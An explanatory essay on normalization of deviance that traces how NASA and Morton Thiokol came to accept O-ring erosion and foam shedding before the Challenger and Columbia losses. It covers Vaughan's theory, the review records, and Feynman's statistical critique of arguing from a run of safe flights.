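# Normalization of deviance and why overseers miss the gradual weakening of assurance

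## The two shuttle losses and the idea drawn from them

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people gradually come to accept departures from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea in 1996 in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger with a fault that its engineers had known about for years. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a different fault with a very similar history.

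At launch, a shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large external tank that fed the orbiter's engines, and two solid-fuel rocket boosters attached to the sides of the tank. Challenger's fault was in a booster, and Columbia's was in the tank.

### Challenger, 28 January 1986

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lifting off from Florida, killing all seven people aboard, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. President Reagan appointed a commission of inquiry under William P. Rogers, a former secretary of state, and gave it three months. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

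Crews at the launch site assembled each booster by stacking four segments. The rim of each upper segment slid into a channel in the rim of the one below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to seal in the gas from the burning fuel. A layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition the gas pushed on the putty, the putty compressed the air in front of it, and the air forced the first ring into the gap it had to seal. The second ring was a backup.

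The first ring had to seal almost at once, because the rising pressure also bent the joint and widened the gap. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so a cold ring can fail to fill the gap as it widens. After the accident, investigators tested rings on a small-scale rig. With a starting gap of 0.004 inches, the rings did not seal at 25°F, and they sealed consistently without leaking only when the temperature reached 55°F. Challenger launched at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Smoke came from the joint within a second of ignition. A flame was visible about 58 seconds into the flight, and the escaping gas then broke up the external tank.

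Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the design permitted no erosion. Yet inspectors found a burned ring after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, and more followed. The Rogers Commission found that both organizations responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

### Columbia, 1 February 2003

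Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Just under 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off the external tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. NASA (2013) put the piece at 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the orbiter. The crew noticed nothing, and staff on the ground saw the strike only the next day, on film. The mission ran its full 16 days. During re-entry, air probably hotter than 5,000°F came in through the hole the foam had made and melted the wing from inside. Columbia broke up over Texas 16 minutes before it was due to land, and its crew of seven died. This account follows the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

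The foam was itself a safety measure. The tank held liquid oxygen at minus 297°F and liquid hydrogen at minus 423°F. Without insulation, the propellants would have boiled and thick ice would have formed on the outside of the tank. Falling ice could have damaged the orbiter. Workers sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam. They shaped thicker ramps by hand over the bipod, the forward fitting that held the orbiter to the tank. The piece that hit Columbia came from the left ramp.

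NASA's original requirements on debris were strict. One began, "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank," and the only exception was for material that the heat of ascent would normally wear away. Another required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table. The designers accepted such a delicate shield because they assumed that only tiny fragments would ever hit it. Each foam strike therefore broke the first requirement and contradicted the assumption behind the second. Most missions still shed foam, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounted that staff came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights.

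Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both inquiries, heard "echoes" of Challenger in the loss of Columbia, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter to the comparison. Before both accidents, engineers decided after the first incident of damage that the design could tolerate it, then took later incidents as evidence that the hardware was behaving as predicted. The Board called this normalization of deviance and gave NASA's organization as much weight as the foam among the causes of the Columbia accident.

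The Board's verdict is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than readers often think, because Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote that chapter. The interpretation therefore depends on her, although the facts about the foam come from the Board's wider investigation.

### A knowing gamble or a mistake

The first widely accepted explanation of Challenger was much simpler. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to fly below 53°F. NASA's managers challenged the analysis. Thiokol's managers conferred off the line, overruled their own engineers and recommended launching. The shuttle program depended on income from commercial satellites, and more flights meant more income. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center in charge of the boosters,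 the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette.

Scholars of regulation call managers of this kind "amoral calculators". In the model, which Vaughan sets out in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, a manager weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the likely penalty and breaks the rule when the gain is larger. Vaughan began her research believing that Challenger was such a case, but *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she gave up that belief. She picked the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's account, studied them in the archives, and found that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules.

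One of her examples concerns the word "waive". In 1985 NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters because of ring damage, and the booster project's manager then waived it before every remaining flight. The Commission's members thought this meant the manager had ignored a ban. At NASA a constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place and had led to an exception. Feynman had been similarly astonished to find "acceptable risk" written on the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to judge every remaining risk acceptable before a launch.

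The "deviance" in her phrase began as a technical term of sorts for hardware that did not perform as its designers had predicted, and it mostly does not mean rule-breaking. The people who accepted these deviations were following their organization's procedures, and in her account they could "carry on as if nothing were wrong" despite repeated evidence that something was. Popular summaries tend to lose this. Columbia Magazine, for example, describes the norms in question as safety protocols, which suggests that people skipped them, although NASA's engineers and managers took the required steps.

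Her case against the knowing gamble is strong but not airtight. It rests on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and on transcripts of 160 official interviews, and she shows that the Commission heard a skewed sample: of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch. All but one of Thiokol's engineers, she reports, ended that evening expecting more damage to the rings and not a catastrophe. (They gave that account after the accident, when it was also the easier thing to remember.)

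Some early documents fit Vaughan's account poorly. In a 1978 memo that the Rogers Commission attributed to the NASA engineer Leon Ray, proper sealing of the joint was "mandatory" to prevent a leak and "catastrophic failure". In a second memo a year later, Thiokol's view of the design was "completely unacceptable". Vaughan answers that "catastrophe" was a routine category in NASA's paperwork that applied to more than 700 shuttle parts, and that Ray later helped to modify the joint and came to regard it as an acceptable risk. That explains how the warnings lost their force, but they were still clear when Ray wrote them. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, objected to her draft on other grounds: "You make us sound like puppets."

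Amoral calculators do exist. Vaughan cites executives who knowingly broke the law by fixing the prices of electrical equipment, and Ford's written comparison of the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the cost of the deaths expected without the redesign. But the criminologist Peter Grabosky found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of the 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that he examined. This matters to overseers because penalties can deter a manager who knows he is gambling, and an inspector may catch him hiding something. Penalties and inspections don't help much when a manager sincerely believes the system is safe and has signed forms that support this belief.

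### Three causes, and the pressure to fly

Vaughan attributes the sincere belief to three causes that worked together. The first is the pattern of decisions. Each time engineers analyzed damage, accepted it and saw the shuttle return, that decision became a precedent for the next. The second is what she calls the culture of production, shared beliefs that made trading off cost, schedule and safety a normal part of good engineering. The third is structural secrecy, in which the division of labor and dependence on other people's information hide how serious a problem is, even though no one is concealing it.

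The culture of production began with the deal NASA made to get funding for the shuttle. During the Apollo moon program of the 1960s, NASA did most of its work in house and valued precise measurement. Support for space spending then fell, partly because of the Vietnam War, and NASA's leaders won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress a reusable "space bus" that would fly many times a year and largely pay for itself. NASA had been built for research, but it now had production cycles and cost targets to meet. It also added many procedures as it passed more work to contractors.

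The older respect for measurement survived all this, and Vaughan argues that it too ended up encouraging NASA to keep flying. Measurements from recovered boosters indicated that the joints were holding. Long tests might have explained the erosion, but they would have meant halting flights, which caused delays and cost money. Engineers who had followed every procedure were reassured by having done so. A manager on the booster project told her in 1992 that he had spent far more of each day on parachutes than on joints, because an expensive booster sank if a parachute failed. He said "we were just eroding O-rings," which cost very little.

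NASA sometimes delayed flights despite pressure to keep to the schedule. It postponed Challenger's last launch three times and the flight before it seven times. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. NASA also stopped flying to fix faults that plainly threatened to destroy a shuttle, such as cracked parts in the fuel lines. Schedule pressure affected decisions about ambiguous problems, the ones the shuttle seemed to be tolerating.

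The same thing happened in the months before Columbia's last flight. In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same bipod ramp hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for a study of the cause, set its deadline for after the next launch, and then let it slip past Columbia's mission as well. At the time, they were working toward a February 2004 launch date for a section of the International Space Station.

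The two inquiries differed over where the pressure came from. The Rogers Commission blamed NASA's leaders for speeding up the launch schedule without the resources to support it. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that this left out the White House and Congress, which set the budgets. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board included them. Some of the pressure on NASA therefore came from the bodies responsible for supervising it.

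### What someone would have had to notice

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued before Vaughan that disasters have long histories. His *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) described an "incubation period" during which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard build up while nobody notices them or grasps what they mean. This period ran from the first troubling tests in 1977 to 1986 for the booster joint, and lasted more than twenty years for the foam. Vaughan observes that a long incubation also gives people more opportunity to intervene.

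The overseer, meaning the person or body responsible for an activity that others carry out and report on, ought to intervene. NASA's top administrators, its safety offices and the committees of Congress were all overseers. Overseers seldom examine a joint themselves, so they rely on assurance, which is the evidence and argument that give someone good reason to believe that a system is safe or that a report is true. Assurance can weaken while the documents look the same. A certificate that a shuttle is fit to fly provides much less assurance if its signatories know only that the last shuttle came home than if they know why the rings burn and how far the burning can go.

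Whether an overseer notices the change depends partly on whether they compare each result with the original standard, a fixed baseline, or with recent results, a moving one. The ring that burned on the second shuttle flight lost 0.053 inches of rubber, the deepest erosion found on the first ring of such a joint in any recovered booster. Every later burn was a design failure by the original standard of no erosion, but a burn half as deep looked unremarkable next to a record that already included the second flight. A moving baseline can be reasonable, because the shuttle was an experimental craft with anomalies on every mission, and an overseer who treated each one as an emergency would never have let it fly.

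The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave some reason to doubt that an overseer could see assurance weakening before a loss. It argued that people can speak of Russian roulette only in hindsight, because each decision, taken on its own, seemed correct at the time. But hindsight is only part of the explanation for Challenger. After that accident, two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage across all the earlier launches and found a plain link between cold and damage. Vaughan accepts that the engineers already had the data on the night before the launch. The 34 people on that night's teleconference had met to discuss the cold, but none of them thought to chart it against damage.

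## How the accepted standard moved with each flight

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan found that the history of the booster joint repeated a five-step cycle. A test or flight produced a signal of potential danger. NASA and Thiokol officially acknowledged the danger, and engineers reviewed the evidence. Managers then officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next sign of damage started the cycle again.

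The standard moved because engineers reviewing the evidence compared new damage mostly with what the previous review had accepted. Each conclusion also went up the hierarchy, where Vaughan says it became the basis for further assessments. An organization can move far from its original standard this way without anyone deciding to, because people only have to approve the latest small difference.

Most of these decisions passed through the Flight Readiness Review, the tiered series of meetings that certified a shuttle as fit to launch. For the boosters, the series began with briefings at Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, and ended at NASA headquarters about ten days before launch. After the accident, the Rogers Commission went through the briefing papers flight by flight, so we can see how people described the damage each time.

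### A backup that might not work

The first signal came in 1977, four years before any shuttle flew, when Thiokol filled a booster case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. Its engineers had expected the pressure to tighten the joint around the O-rings, but the metal parts bent away from each other, by as much as 0.052 inches at the first ring. Engineers named this "joint rotation". Thiokol doubted that it would cause significant problems and scheduled no tests to check.

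Leon Ray, the NASA engineer whose later memos warned of catastrophe, wrote that October that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". In 1979 he took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one thought NASA was asking the ring to do more than it was designed to do, and suggested a different type of seal. A review committee set up by NASA in 1980 asked for a burst test with one ring removed, and for motor firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40°F to 90°F. NASA replied that tests it had finished or was already running met the intent of the request, and the committee passed the motor that September. The joint had therefore gone through signal, review and acceptance before its first launch.

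NASA also rated each part by what would happen if it failed. "Criticality 1" meant that the part's failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. "Criticality 1R" (R for redundant) meant that this could happen only if a backup failed too. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint 1R because it had a second ring. But NASA also wrote in the joint's entry that joint rotation loosened the second ring once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure, and that nobody knew whether the ring could still seal after that. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program at the time of the accident, told the Rogers Commission that he would have rated the joint 1 based on this wording.

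New tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers, and on 17 December they changed the rating to 1. The joint now broke a NASA rule that flight systems must be able to survive a failure. On 28 March 1983 L. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed a waiver of that rule. The next shuttle took off a week later. Two NASA managers said in interviews that the agency had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied this and said that people in the program had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had".

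Accounts differ about what happened to the rating afterward. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA later demoted the joint to 1R. The Rogers Commission, which had looked at the joint much more closely, reported no such decision. It found that the official rating stayed at 1, while Marshall and Thiokol kept writing 1R on most of their problem reports. One tracking system still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident. Marshall's head of quality assurance called this "a sheer quality escape", NASA's term for a lapse in its checks. (The joint between the booster and its exhaust nozzle really was rated 1R, which can't have helped.)

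According to the earlier account, which is better documented, NASA made the rating more cautious and then carried on much as before. Several senior managers, including Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project from November 1982, still believed that the second ring would work unless the parts of a joint fit together unusually badly. The critical items list did not contain that exception. Even the Thiokol document that justified flying with a single working ring included a calculation that the second ring would stay in place.

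### Twelve flights with burned rings

Twelve of the 24 flights before Challenger's last one came back with erosion on at least one O-ring. The table, drawn from papers that the Rogers Commission collected, gives the deepest erosion on each of those flights and the description that headquarters received at its next readiness review. Crews assembled the "field" joints at the launch site, including the one whose failure destroyed Challenger. "Nozzle" joints connected the booster to its exhaust nozzle.

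| Launch | Deepest erosion (inches) | Joint | Description at the next headquarters review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov 1981 | 0.053 | Field | None |
| 3 Feb 1984 | 0.040 | Field | "Acceptable" |
| 6 Apr 1984 | 0.034 | Nozzle | None |
| 30 Aug 1984 | 0.046 | Nozzle | "Allowable" |
| 24 Jan 1985 | 0.038 | Field | "Acceptable risk" |
| 12 Apr 1985 | 0.068 | Nozzle | None |
| 29 Apr 1985 | 0.171 | Nozzle | "Closed" |
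| 17 Jun 1985 | 0.023 | Nozzle | None |
| 27 Aug 1985 | 0.064 | Nozzle | "Within experience base" |
| 30 Oct 1985 | 0.075 | Nozzle | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 26 Nov 1985 | 0.039 | Nozzle | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 12 Jan 1986 | 0.011 | Nozzle | "No 61-C flight anomalies" |

The deepest burn on a field joint before the accident was the first one, so the measurements don't show the steady worsening that people often picture. But burns became much more frequent and new kinds of damage appeared, while the descriptions of the damage grew milder. By the end of 1985, a burned ring no longer counted as an anomaly.

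The record also fits the five-step cycle imperfectly. Reviewers did not discuss the 1981 burn before the next flight, so the official acknowledgment came more than two years late. Engineers did investigate the burn, and "they thought they knew what had happened," Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty for letting through a narrow jet of hot gas, and NASA switched to a new putty in 1983.

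After the burns of February 1984, Thiokol and Marshall used numbers to justify accepting damage to the rings. Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. Marshall presented these figures as the reason to fly, although they differed by only about 5 percent. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, complained that Thiokol had not supplied the data to justify its confidence in a damaged ring. Headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints but treated the request as separate from the readiness review, so the next shuttle could fly without an answer. Thiokol gave its final response in August 1985.

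A change to a safety check probably caused many of the burns. Before launch, crews pumped air into each joint to see whether the rings leaked. The putty could hide a leak, so NASA gradually raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch to make sure that the air broke through, but this left holes in the putty. The first nine flights had produced one damaged ring in a field joint, but after the increase more than half of the flights had damage in those joints. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent as the pressure went up. The Rogers Commission linked the erosion to the increased pressure, and engineers at both organizations knew about the connection. Being able to explain the extra burns probably made the burns less alarming to them.

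### The cold launch and the launch constraint

On 24 January 1985 a shuttle took off after three exceptionally cold nights, with its O-rings at 53°F. The deepest burn, 0.038 inches, was nothing new, but it happened in a new way. Most earlier burns came from jets that hit a ring after it had sealed. This time hot gas got past the first ring in two field joints before the ring had sealed, which engineers called "blow-by". In one of those joints soot covered almost a third of the circumference, and the heat reached the second ring. Roger Boisjoly, who examined the joint for Thiokol, told the Rogers Commission that the grease between the rings was black "just like coal" and mixed with residue from the putty and the rubber. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board instead wrote of blackened putty.

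Two weeks later, Thiokol reported that low temperature made blow-by more likely, warned that the next flight could behave the same way, and concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". The chart presented to headquarters on 21 February justified the risk by the short exposure to hot gas and by redundancy, and cited the readiness review of March 1984. That review had dealt with jets hitting a ring that had already sealed, but NASA was using it to accept a ring that had sealed late. NASA was also counting on a backup that it had treated as unreliable in its own rating for two years.

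Thiokol then tested how well the rubber followed a widening gap. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. They had these results by early June 1985.

Later that month, inspectors opened a nozzle joint from the flight of 29 April. The first ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and the second had lost 0.032 inches. In February Thiokol had predicted maximums of 0.070 and 0.004 inches. The Rogers Commission applied the same error to a field joint and calculated a burn of 0.225 inches, which would have gone through most of the ring.

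Mulloy responded by imposing the launch constraint. Under NASA's definition, a constraint stood until someone had fixed the problem or had shown good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Marshall attributed the problem to a ring that had been faulty from the start, and said a leak check at only 100 pounds per square inch had missed the fault. The remedy was to check nozzle joints at 200, the pressure already used on the field joints. On 2 July Mulloy presented the problem to headquarters as closed, and he waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He testified that he had waived it for Challenger's last flight as well, but the Commission found no record of that waiver.

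Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that before each waiver he checked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base", meaning the record of past results. Sally Ride suggested to him that if the prediction for the nozzle joint had failed so badly, the prediction for the field joint should be suspect too. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the stronger leak check. His answer was reasonable if a missed leak was the whole explanation, but it left the prediction untested.

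The October 1985 flight shows how earlier damage loosened the standard. Its worst burn, 0.075 inches, was deeper than the maximum Thiokol had predicted in February, though less than half as deep as the 0.171-inch burn from April. Mulloy reported it to headquarters as within previously accepted experience. The April failure had led to a launch constraint that summer, but by November it was part of the record that made later damage look ordinary. Robert Hotz, another member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight had gone up as the erosion did. Mulloy agreed after checking that Hotz meant the case in which the first ring had failed to seal.

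At least one insider saw this happening. On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's head of engineering that flying without fear of failure while looking for a fix was a "mistakenly accepted position." If the nozzle joint's problem occurred in a field joint, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held.

Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the joint. In December 1985, while the task force was still working, Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, drew up 17 reasons for closing the joint problem. When the Commission asked him why anyone would close a problem that he was still trying to fix, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry of 23 January 1986 recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the closure and that the entry was a clerical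 error. Because of the entry, the quality staff who checked the list of open problems did not raise the constraint at the readiness review for Challenger, which launched five days after the entry.

### Foam as a maintenance problem

The accepted standard for foam loss changed in the same way over two decades, though the record has more gaps because cameras often failed to capture the tank. Columbia needed more than 300 new heat-shield tiles after the first shuttle flight in April 1981. Engineers said afterward that if they had expected so much debris, they would have struggled to clear the orbiter for launch.

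The first known loss of foam from the left bipod ramp, the part that later destroyed Columbia, came in June 1983. The missing piece measured 19 by 12 inches. NASA classed the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that before the next launch someone had to resolve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or crew. Managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing in the readiness papers about stopping the foam from coming off. After a second loss in January 1990, engineers made small vent holes in the foam, on the theory that trapped gas was pushing it off. The Board's later experiments pointed to other mechanisms.

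In June 1992 the ramp lost a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches, close to the size of the one that hit Columbia. Inspectors found a nine-inch gouge in the tiles, the largest area of tile damage the program had seen. Two NASA offices closed the matter separately. One called the damage an "accepted risk", which NASA defined as a real threat that managers judged tolerable and unlikely to recur. The other decided that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue", meaning that it posed no threat. Nobody reconciled the two labels, and the Board concluded that managers came to confuse them.

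After Challenger, NASA introduced a third label, "in-family", to separate familiar problems from new ones so that the new ones would get more attention. A problem was in-family if people had experienced, analyzed and understood it before. The program could approve even out-of-limits performance as in-family once it had happened before, so the rules now allowed the baseline to move. By 1993 NASA was closing foam anomalies as in-family. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this "a strange term indeed for a violation of system requirements".

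NASA could still use the label to identify a sudden change. After a launch in November 1997, Columbia returned with 308 marks on its heat shield, 109 of them more than an inch across, and NASA declared the damage "out-of-family". Engineers traced the increase to a new gas used to make the foam. They thinned and vented the affected areas over the next nine missions, and managers closed the anomaly once shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that this was the level of earlier flights. Those flights had also broken the rule against debris, so NASA's extensive work had only brought shedding back to a familiar level that still violated the rule.

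On 7 October 2002, during mission STS-112, a 4 by 5 by 12 inch block of foam hit a booster and left a gouge three inches deep in the insulation of the ring that attached the booster to the tank. NASA's image analysts recommended classing the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier loss of bipod foam it knew of. The program's managers instead classed it as an "action", a lower status that allowed flights to continue while the tank project studied the cause.

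The tank project defended this at the readiness review for the following flight, on 31 October. In its slides, it wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed and put the chance of losing foam at "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The Board responded that it would be just as accurate to say the chance was as high as before. Participants argued over the wording and changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", which was more honest, but the tank stayed the same. The rules did not require reviewers to discuss an open action, so the papers for Columbia's last readiness review left out the STS-112 foam.

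After the accident, the Board counted seven foam losses from the left ramp, including Columbia's, in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. Nobody had noticed two of the seven, in October 1992 and March 1994, until the Board asked NASA to look at the pictures again.

### Mixed, weak and routine signals

NASA could respond quickly to an anomaly. It stopped flying, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracks in part of the propellant system, because engineers could see how those faults would destroy a shuttle. Vaughan argues that the people watching the O-rings and the foam never got such a strong signal, and she describes three forms that the weaker signals took.

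A mixed signal is damage followed by flights with less damage or none. After the burns of August 1984, the next two shuttles returned with undamaged rings. Engineers could learn a joint's condition only after a booster came back, and Columbia Magazine notes that the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. A weak signal comes from circumstances so unusual that people doubt they will recur. The soot of January 1985 looked very serious until Thiokol attributed it to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Routine signals occur so often that they seem to show the machine is working as predicted. The burns had become routine by late 1985, and tile damage was routine for most of the program. Engineers also considered each incident separately, which made a trend harder to see.

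The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the experience base to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger departures from the design. The comparison fits the nozzle joints, where the burn of April 1985 expanded the experience base to include the burns that followed. It is less exact for the field joints, where the later burns were shallower than the first and the experience base expanded to include a new kind of damage. The Board also noted that the booster engineers left a series of increasingly worried memos, but it found nothing similar for the foam.

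Vaughan's account explains why sensible people were reassured, but some of the reassurance was weaker than it looked even at the time. Many of the foam program's apparently clean flights had no usable pictures of the ramp, so they weren't evidence that a fix had worked. On two others, the pictures showed a loss that nobody spotted. The booster engineers' evidence had a similar gap. By June 1985 their own tests indicated that a cold ring might not seal, so treating January's damage as a freak event depended on Florida staying warm. The Board found that better temperature data remained a low priority, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to return, but the following January brought colder weather.

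## What a run of safe flights does and does not prove

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times and brought every crew home. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, found that reviewers often argued from this record that if the last flight had carried a risk without failing, the next flight could carry it too. A short calculation shows how weak this argument is.

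### The arithmetic of 24 safe flights

Suppose that every flight has the same chance of disaster, p, and that the outcome of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of a single safe flight is 1 − p, so the chance of 24 in a row is (1 − p)^24. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that gives such a run a 5 percent chance, which here is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7 percent. At 95 percent confidence, 24 safe flights are therefore compatible with losing a shuttle about once in every nine launches.

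That is an upper bound, and the true risk could have been far lower. A quicker way to estimate the bound, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials, which gives 12.5 percent here. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require this rule when a particular side effect never appears in a drug trial, because the drug could still cause it.

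A single best estimate requires an assumption about what seemed likely before the first launch. If every probability of loss per flight from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, the average estimate after n safe flights is 1/(n + 2). For 24 flights that is 1/26, or about 3.8 percent. This assumption is very pessimistic, because it gives the first shuttle an even chance of being lost, and anyone with good test data should start with a lower estimate. But then most of the confidence comes from the tests rather than the flights.

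The table shows how often a shuttle with a given risk of loss would complete a run of flights safely. The last column uses the 87 safe missions between Challenger and Columbia. Columbia was the second loss in 113 flights, according to *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk*.

| True risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of 87 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.01% |
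| 1 in 25 | 38% | 3% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 42% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 99.9% |

The last two rows are the estimates that Feynman heard at NASA. Working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Management put it at 1 in 100,000, which Feynman translated as one expected loss in 300 years of daily launches. After the first 24 flights, someone who had started out considering the two estimates equally likely should have favored management's by only about 56 to 44. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches, to establish management's figure at 95 percent confidence from the flight record alone.

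### Near failures as evidence

Past flights of solid-fuel rockets gave better evidence on the boosters. NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Many of those failures came from early faults in new designs, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. He thought that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100 but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle carried two boosters, which doubled the risk.

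NASA officials rejected the comparison because Ullian's rockets had carried no people. In a 1985 study they argued that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant success was nearly certain or that it ought to be. The officials also said crewed programs relied on engineering judgment rather than numerical probabilities, although NASA's own engineers judged the risk a thousand times higher than management did.

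His more important objection was that the 24 flights had not been a clean run. If the risk really were 1 in 100,000, he wrote, NASA would see nothing but perfect flights. A much larger risk would show itself in "troubles, near failures", and half of the flights before Challenger had come back with burned O-rings. Counting only whether the shuttle returned throws this information away. (Researchers have since run experiments on how readily people file near misses as successes.)

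One chart in the Commission's files makes the same damage look reassuring. In it, NASA reported that only 6 of 171 field joints had any erosion of the first ring, and that the first ring had "sealed effectively even with erosion" in every field joint examined. The first ring had failed to seal in one nozzle joint, but NASA described the damage to the backup ring as only a quarter of the estimated safe depth.

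Officials used similar reasoning to clear Challenger for launch. The cold flight of January 1985 had burned a ring a third as deep as the cut that made one fail in a test, so they claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing.

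The comparison is slightly unfair to Thiokol, which had calculated the maximum amount of rubber a jet of gas could remove. A burn a third of the way to failure would be reassuring if engineers knew what stopped it there. Feynman accepted this point but replied that the engineers did not know. Their formula assumed that erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat, a figure that came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some measurements were twice the value on the line and others half, so a burn twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. The strength of the jet also depended on holes in the putty, which nobody could predict. Even a ring with little erosion could let gas past.

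Feynman wanted to know whether the boosters were a special case, so he also examined the shuttle's main engines. NASA had apparently started with a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft. Under that rule, an engine could be certified for a given time only after two samples had run for twice that long without a failure. NASA later applied the rule to separate parts, because it replaced so many of them between flights. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit.

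When people objected that the factor of two had gone, NASA answered that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that was 1,900. Two other turbines had run at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them. The limit was also less cautious than it looked, because inspectors had last found the blades intact at 1,100 seconds and the cracks could have started any time after that. Later tests found some cracks at 1,150 seconds. NASA's final defense was to count only a broken blade as a failure, whereas the FAA counted a crack. By NASA's definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that cracks might always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew this.

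### The flights without damage

When people considered the effect of cold weather on the O-rings, they relied on the flights with damage and passed over the clean ones, the reverse of what happened with the turbine blades. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 31°F, and the people who discussed it by teleconference the night before had figures for the seven earlier flights with heat damage to the O-rings in field joints. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reconstructed the problem in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1989. Cherry's *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, reprints their introduction.

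The number of damaged rings on the seven flights forms a U when plotted against temperature. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had three damaged rings. Five flights between 57°F and 70°F had one each, and the warmest, at 75°F, had two. It was reasonable to conclude from these points that temperature made no clear difference. The U rises on the right only because the warmest flight had two damaged rings instead of one, and Cherry wonders whether people would have read the data correctly if it had had one.

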